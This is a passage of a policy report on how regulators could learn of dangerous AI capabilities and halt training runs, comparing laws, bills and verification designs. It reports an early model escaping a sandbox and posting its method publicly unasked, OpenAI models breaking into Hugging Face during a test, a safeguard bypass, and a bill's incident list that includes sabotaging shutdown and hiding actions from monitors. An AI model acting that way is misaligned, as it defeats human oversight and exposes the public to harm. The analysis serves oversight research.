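Before opening Mythos Preview to wide internal use, Anthropic held a 24-hour review in which a team ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. The review mainly tested whether the model would misbehave, not whether it could help attackers, but it shows that a fast review can miss important behavior. Anthropic later found that it had missed the most concerning behavior, which emerged only when staff used the model for long tasks under monitoring. In one case, an early version broke out of a sandbox, as a tester had asked, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites.

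OpenAI took much longer to reach a firm conclusion about Astra's hacking ability, 25 days from its first warning. If the company in the invented run also took 25 days after its test on day 60, it would confirm the finding on day 85. Under a rule that required notification only after a firm finding, the order would then arrive on day 99 and prevent one day of training.

Governments can decide quickly. On a Thursday in June 2026, Amazon's chief executive warned officials that his researchers had got Anthropic's new Fable 5 model to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. By Friday evening, the Commerce Department had barred Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and its underlying model to foreign nationals (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. A decision that fast would move the order in the invented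 run from day 81 to day 75.

But officials made that decision about a model already on the market, which Amazon could test. Only the developer has access to an unfinished model, so nobody outside is likely to raise the alarm. The evidence was also disputed. Anthropic's chief executive argued that the bypass was narrow, and the two sides gave different accounts of the warning the company had received. A regulator that wanted firmer evidence would need to run its own tests. If those took 30 days, the maximum period of government access in the voluntary framework from June 2026, the order would come on day 104.

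### Capabilities that appear after the main run

Some capabilities appear only in post-training, or when the developer connects the model to new tools or lets it work longer. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

Internal use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. These were failures of behavior rather than dangerous capabilities, but short tests could also miss a capability that needs days of uninterrupted work.

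Suppose the invented model can't guide a novice through making a nerve agent when training ends, but gains the ability on day 130, when engineers connect it to chemistry software. By then it would be too late for the regulator to stop training. If the company kept testing every 30 days, the next test would be on day 150, and the regulator could act on day 171, 11 days after release. If the company tested the model on the day it connected the software, the regulator could act on day 151, in time to block the release if it had that power.

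The EU Code lets companies schedule tests around changes like this, but doesn't require them to. A law could require a new test whenever a developer gives a model an important new tool. It would have to define "important" narrowly, because engineers connect models to new software all the time.

### What remains after a halt

When the order arrives on day 81, the company still has the model. If it has saved a copy every day, 37 of the copies on its servers have the capability, and a thief would need to steal only one of them. Staff can also keep using the latest copy unless the order forbids it.

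People can gain unauthorized access to a model that its developer withholds from the public. Three people reportedly did so with Mythos, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from Cal OES, California's emergency office. Anthropic said it had revoked their access. A company can do that when it runs the model on servers it controls, but it can't take back stolen weights.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. After its August 7 finding about Astra, the company began monitoring all use of the model with tools, not only training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By August 18, some Astra training had resumed under the strictest security rules, but a significant number of other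 tasks were still on hold.

A halt order would need similar terms on security and internal use. It could also require the company to delete the dangerous copies, but that would achieve little by itself, because a company that kept its copy from day 44 could regain the capability by repeating one day of training. Deleting everything after day 20 would set the company back 25 days, but it would also destroy much harmless work.

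Stopping the run is still useful, because another 19 days of training could make the model better at the same task or give it other dangerous abilities. But protecting the copies is more urgent, and the company can do that without waiting for the regulator. If it restricted access as soon as it saw the scores on day 60, the copies would go 15 days without extra protection instead of 36.

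## Halt powers and the notices they would rely on

No US or EU law clearly lets an official order a company to stop training a model because of what it can do, as the regulator does on day 81 of the invented run. Most of the proposed powers would cover only release and use. In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market, but it had to use export law.

### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

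Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an order at 5:21 pm that Friday to suspend access by all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

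The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the order was most likely based on a 2018 export control law, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a license for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

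The order followed the warning from Amazon's chief executive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had identified several software vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the order arrived, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government, and the letter gave no details. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it reports that government testers at CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

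On June 26 the department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). DW reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported technique and agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security risks.

According to Lawfare, an official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay the release and that the company declined. Officials therefore seem to have had concerns before June 9, but they used a legal power only after the release, when another company brought them a test result that no law had required anyone to send. Export law is also not well suited to stopping a training run, because it controls who gets access to a technology. A ban on foreign employees could slow a run considerably, but the American staff could continue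 it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the June order, for which the department had to "awkwardly use an export law", as one reason for the bill. The bill was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

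The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to cut off a model's users, stop the model from producing answers or shut it down. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If it disobeyed, it could owe $20 million a day.

The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident", which has to happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing. There are four kinds:

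- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Companies would have to report the same incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Matching the notice to the power is sensible because companies would have to report every event that allows an order, but 15 days is a long time in an emergency.

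A test result could never lead to an order. If seven of ten novices planned a workable synthesis with the invented model's help, the company would not have to report the result, and the Secretary could not act on it.

The exclusion for testing also makes it hard to apply the bill to the two events the sponsors cite. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the Secretary would have to argue that the test ended once the models left the sandbox. That argument is plausible because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The Fable 5 event would be harder to cover, because the model did what Amazon's researchers asked and nobody has reported any harm.

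The bill doesn't mention training. Its list of possible orders isn't exhaustive, so the government could argue that shutting down a system includes halting its training. But the bill covers only companies that sell access to their technology, and the listed orders concern models that people are already using.

### Powers to block a release

The European Union already has a power of this kind. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The AI Office carries out the evaluations and can demand access to the model. An order to reduce a risk might include a pause in training, since a model's life starts with pre-training under the Commission's guidelines, but the article doesn't mention a pause and no court has ruled on the question. The office would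 learn of a problem through the compute notices, Code of Practice documents and information requests it already uses.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed letting the US government "block or deter" deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits this power to models above 10^25 FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Officials would learn about the risks from the company's published test results and from a published review of them by at least one independent evaluator.

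The company's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, is more specific and much narrower. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block a model, and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that no other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

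If the draft had been law in June, the department would probably have needed to convince a judge that the Fable 5 bypass put more than 50 people in imminent danger, which would have been very hard if weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic said in June that it supports a government power to block unsafe deployments through a process "grounded in technical facts". Critics of the draft think it would make dangerous models harder to stop, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it called imprecise.

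Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The model could presumably stay off the market until the company won, whereas Anthropic's draft keeps a model available until the government wins in court. By mid-September the senators had not published the text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. The FRONTIER Act in the House would also let the government stop the deployment of risky models.

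The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft would make it hard to halt training even if the power covered training. On day 50 of the invented run, the model is on the company's own servers and the public cannot use it. A judge could accept that the model would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands and still find no imminent risk.

### Powers that would cover training

California's government published recommendations on November 18 that go further than any of these. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The summary doesn't specify whether a shutdown order could stop a training run, but testing during training could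 at least alert the state to a capability in time to use such a power.

The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The cap would limit how companies develop models and could apply during training. The definition has much the same weakness as "unprompted" in the AI Incident Reporting Act, because a company could have one engineer approve each step and argue that humans were still involved.

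A proposed California ballot initiative would require companies to give notice before they expand a model's capabilities. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, a new commission could delay an expansion in limited circumstances and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. Because companies would give notice before the expansion, they couldn't report capabilities they didn't expect.

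The most complete design is in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It proposes letting senior federal officials temporarily halt a company's development, internal use or release of a model. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, so the problem with locked-up models arises here too.

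ARI's second proposal avoids this problem. Each developer's safety framework would have to specify thresholds based on evaluation results or model behavior, the conditions for stopping development, and when the company would notify federal authorities. The government would set minimum standards for the frameworks, check whether companies followed them, and penalize those that didn't. If a company's framework required it to stop training once novices could plan a nerve agent with the model's help, the government could enforce that promise without proving that anyone was in imminent danger.

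Developers would make separate disclosures about automated AI research, modeled on the filings that listed companies make to the US securities regulator. They would report every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. They would have to state what share of their computing power goes to autonomous research and how much of the resulting work humans review. ARI's test of meaningful oversight is whether a supervisor can still check the output properly, given its volume and speed. An engineer who approved 400 experiments in an afternoon would fail that test.

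These filings could easily arrive during training, because they concern how a company makes its models. The government would learn by about day 51 of a change discovered on day 45 of the invented run, but a finding about nerve agents wouldn't require a filing.

| Power | Who decides | What allows it to act | Does it cover training? | How the authority would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | European Commission | Serious concern after an evaluation, or need to restrict a model | Not explicitly | Code documents, information requests, its own tests |
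| Export controls, as used in June 2026 (law) | Commerce Department | A national security concern | No | A warning from another company, in this case |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident outside testing | Not explicitly | The developer's report within 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federal government | A risky model; one commentary limits this to large events | No | Incident reports within 72 hours, audits |
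| Senate draft | Federal government | A model judged unsafe | No | Safety tests, by whom is disputed |
| Anthropic's June framework | Federal government | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | No | Published results and an evaluator's review |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Apparently not | Evaluators' reports within 72 hours |
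| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency | Unclear for shutdowns; yes for the cap on self-improvement | Independent testing during training, incident reports |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior federal officials, then a court | Present or imminent severe harm | Yes | Government examiners, incident reports, research filings |

### Four ways to connect a notice to a halt

To support a halt, a notice must arrive before training ends, concern the capability itself, reach someone who can stop the run, and be checkable by an outsider. Four designs each meet a different set of these requirements.

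| Design | In time? | About the capability? | Reaches someone who can halt training? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rule | Yes, with a fixed test schedule | Yes | Only with a new halt power | Only partly, if the developer runs the tests |
| Government testing under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside evaluators with standing access | Yes | Yes | Not under the current agreements | Yes, within the agreed scope |
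| Halt based on compute alone | Yes | No | Yes, if the agreement creates an enforcer | To some degree |

### A staged rule

Under a staged rule, a developer that crossed a compute threshold would have to test for dangerous capabilities on a schedule and notify the regulator if it found any. Incident reports would reveal some of what the tests missed. ARI's blueprint is close to this, though it doesn't set an interval between tests.

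Suppose a law required tests every ten days from the day a run passed 10^26 FLOP and allowed three days for notice. The company would test the hypothetical model on days 20, 30, 40 and 50. If judging the result and the regulator's decision each took a week, as before, the company would confirm the finding on day 57 and report it by day 60. The regulator would order the halt on day 67, with 33 days of training left.

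The company still runs the tests, so the regulator depends on how hard the company tries. It would help to require companies to disclose the time, tools and number of attempts that went into testing, and to require an independent second test before any halt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* objects that evaluations can't catch failures nobody has thought to test for, and that objection applies fully to this design.

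Incident reports would help with unforeseen failures, but they are a useful backstop only if they cover more models than the testing rule does. California requires them only for models above 10^26 FLOP. A distilled model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would fall below that threshold, so if the testing rule used the same one, the developer wouldn't have to test the model or report to California even if it injured someone. Legislators could remove the compute threshold for incident reports without burdening many companies, since those with no incidents would have nothing to file.

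### Government testing

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would run its own evaluations, so it wouldn't have to trust a company to interpret an ambiguous result against its own interests. Developers would have to give the department the materials it requested, including code, training data and model weights, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

In the hypothetical run, the disclosure could come on day 160, too late for a halt, and a dangerous result wouldn't automatically lead to a halt anyway. The bill mainly produces a plan for permanent federal oversight, due within 360 days, which could recommend licensing or even nationalization. In its commentary, MIRI praises the bill as a foundation for later action but doesn't present it as a way to stop development.

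Congress could change both parts by giving officials access to saved copies during training and the power to act on what they found. If officials tested every ten days, they would have their result on day 57 and could order a halt on day 64, only three days earlier than under the staged rule. The main advantage of government testing is therefore that officials can trust the result.

It would need a lot of skilled people. ARI wants the government to conduct all examinations at first, but expects that the government probably couldn't keep examining every developer and every kind of risk as their numbers grow. A June discussion draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would give CAISI $100 million a year, partly to build and oversee a program of outside auditors, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

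Copying weights to a government laboratory would also give spies another place to steal them from. Officials could avoid most of that risk by testing at the company. A harder problem is that a government may want to use a model that is very good at hacking, which gives the government a reason to let training continue.

### Outside evaluators with standing access

Anthropic has given a team from METR employee-like access and has discussed similar arrangements with other organizations, including Hugging Face. In October 2026 the company announced that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

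An outside evaluator based at the company can learn of a result almost as soon as the staff do. If required to report worrying scores within 72 hours, the evaluator would notify the regulator of the invented trial's results by day 53, a day before the company finished its own write-up. Standing access also lets the evaluator notice tests that the company cancels or cuts short, which a report of results would not show.

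The announced arrangements are voluntary, and a published report isn't a notice to a regulator with the power to act. Anthropic's October draft would add a duty to notify the Commerce Department, but only of imminent mass-casualty risks and only after an assessment is complete. A law could require both standing access and notice, with a lower threshold for notice than for a halt.

Critics worry about who would choose and pay the evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, a company could pay its evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. I think he is right about the incentive, because a company can reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again.

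ARI proposes to pass fees through a fund that the regulator runs, limit how much of an evaluator's revenue can come from one developer, rotate evaluators, and eventually have the government assign one of the two examiners for each kind of risk. California has already enacted laws creating a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organizations.

A Massachusetts proposal that Anthropic supports and OpenAI and Google oppose would require an independent evaluation every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The invented run is shorter than four months, so an evaluator who visited only when an assessment was due could miss it.

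### A halt based on compute alone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP without waiting for a test result. This limit, from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is a tenth of the EU's notice threshold. The invented run would reach it in less than five hours. GPT-4, from 2023, used about 21 times the proposed limit.

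This design meets the timing requirement better than any other, because inspectors could prevent a run from starting. It fails the requirement that the notice concern the capability, but its supporters would say that requirement is mistaken. MIRI's commentary on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill argues that superintelligence would threaten everyone even before its developer started using it internally. If that's true, a test on a finished or nearly finished model, and the order that followed it, could come too late.

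The obvious objection to the ban is that it would stop a lot of harmless and useful work, including work on models much weaker than those companies already sell. It also wouldn't remove the dangerous models that already exist. Someone who thinks tests can identify most dangerous models in time has little reason to accept the ban. Supporters and opponents disagree mainly about how much warning there will be.

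A lower limit stays effective for longer. If the compute needed for the invented model's dangerous capability halved every year, it would fall below 10^26 FLOP after 14 months and below 10^24 FLOP after nearly eight years. MIRI's agreement would try to make its limit last longer by restricting research into more efficient training. But algorithms are much easier to hide than data centers, so enforcing this restriction would require far more intrusive monitoring than counting chips.

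### Checking between states

If one country halts a training run and its rival doesn't, the rival gains a lead, so governments have a strong reason to want an agreement that each side can check. Using large amounts of compute leaves physical evidence. If each of the invented company's 145,000 chips used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the data center would need about 200 megawatts. Another government could see the buildings and power lines in satellite images and compare them with records of chip sales.

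It couldn't detect what the chips were doing. The same data center could be training a new model or answering questions for users of an old one, and a state could split a training run between sites. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to enter the data center or have trusted monitoring equipment on the chips. Even at home, regulators rely on companies' own compute figures, which suggests that a foreign rival's would be hard to check.

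Low limits are also harder to verify. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second per chip, the number of chips a state would need to reach a limit in 100 days is:

N = limit ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6)

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000 chips, which would use around 40 megawatts. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 290, which would fit in an ordinary building and use around 0.4 megawatts. This is why MIRI's agreement would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. The 10^24 limit would take longer to become obsolete, but states would have to keep track of far smaller groups of chips.

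A capability has no comparable sign that outsiders can see. Foreign testers would need access to the model, and the host would worry that they might steal the weights or learn new methods of attack. The testers' government would worry that its questions about weapons could reveal what it knows. Even if it granted access, a state that wanted to keep a hacking model could limit the testers' time and tools so much that a negative result would mean little.

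It may be most practical for states to check each other's compute and leave capability tests to national regulators, who would share serious findings. Such an agreement would still depend on each government to disclose capabilities that its own intelligence agencies might want. Evaluators trusted by both sides could reduce that dependence, but only if the host government let them in before training ended.

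Britain's proposed Manchester Compact shows that diplomacy is currently far from an agreement to halt training. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, where companies train most of the leading models. The announced topics don't include a limit on compute or a duty to stop training.

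Disclosure of incidents is probably the easiest of these to agree on, because an incident can cause harm in one country when the developer is in another. Australia could have learned of the Medicare breach much sooner under such a rule. "Disclosure of risks" could include dangerous capabilities found in tests, but only if the negotiators specify this and set a deadline.

Independent checks across borders would also require governments to change how they use their national security powers. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the American order of June 12 barred all foreign nationals from the model, with no announced exception for testers from allied governments.
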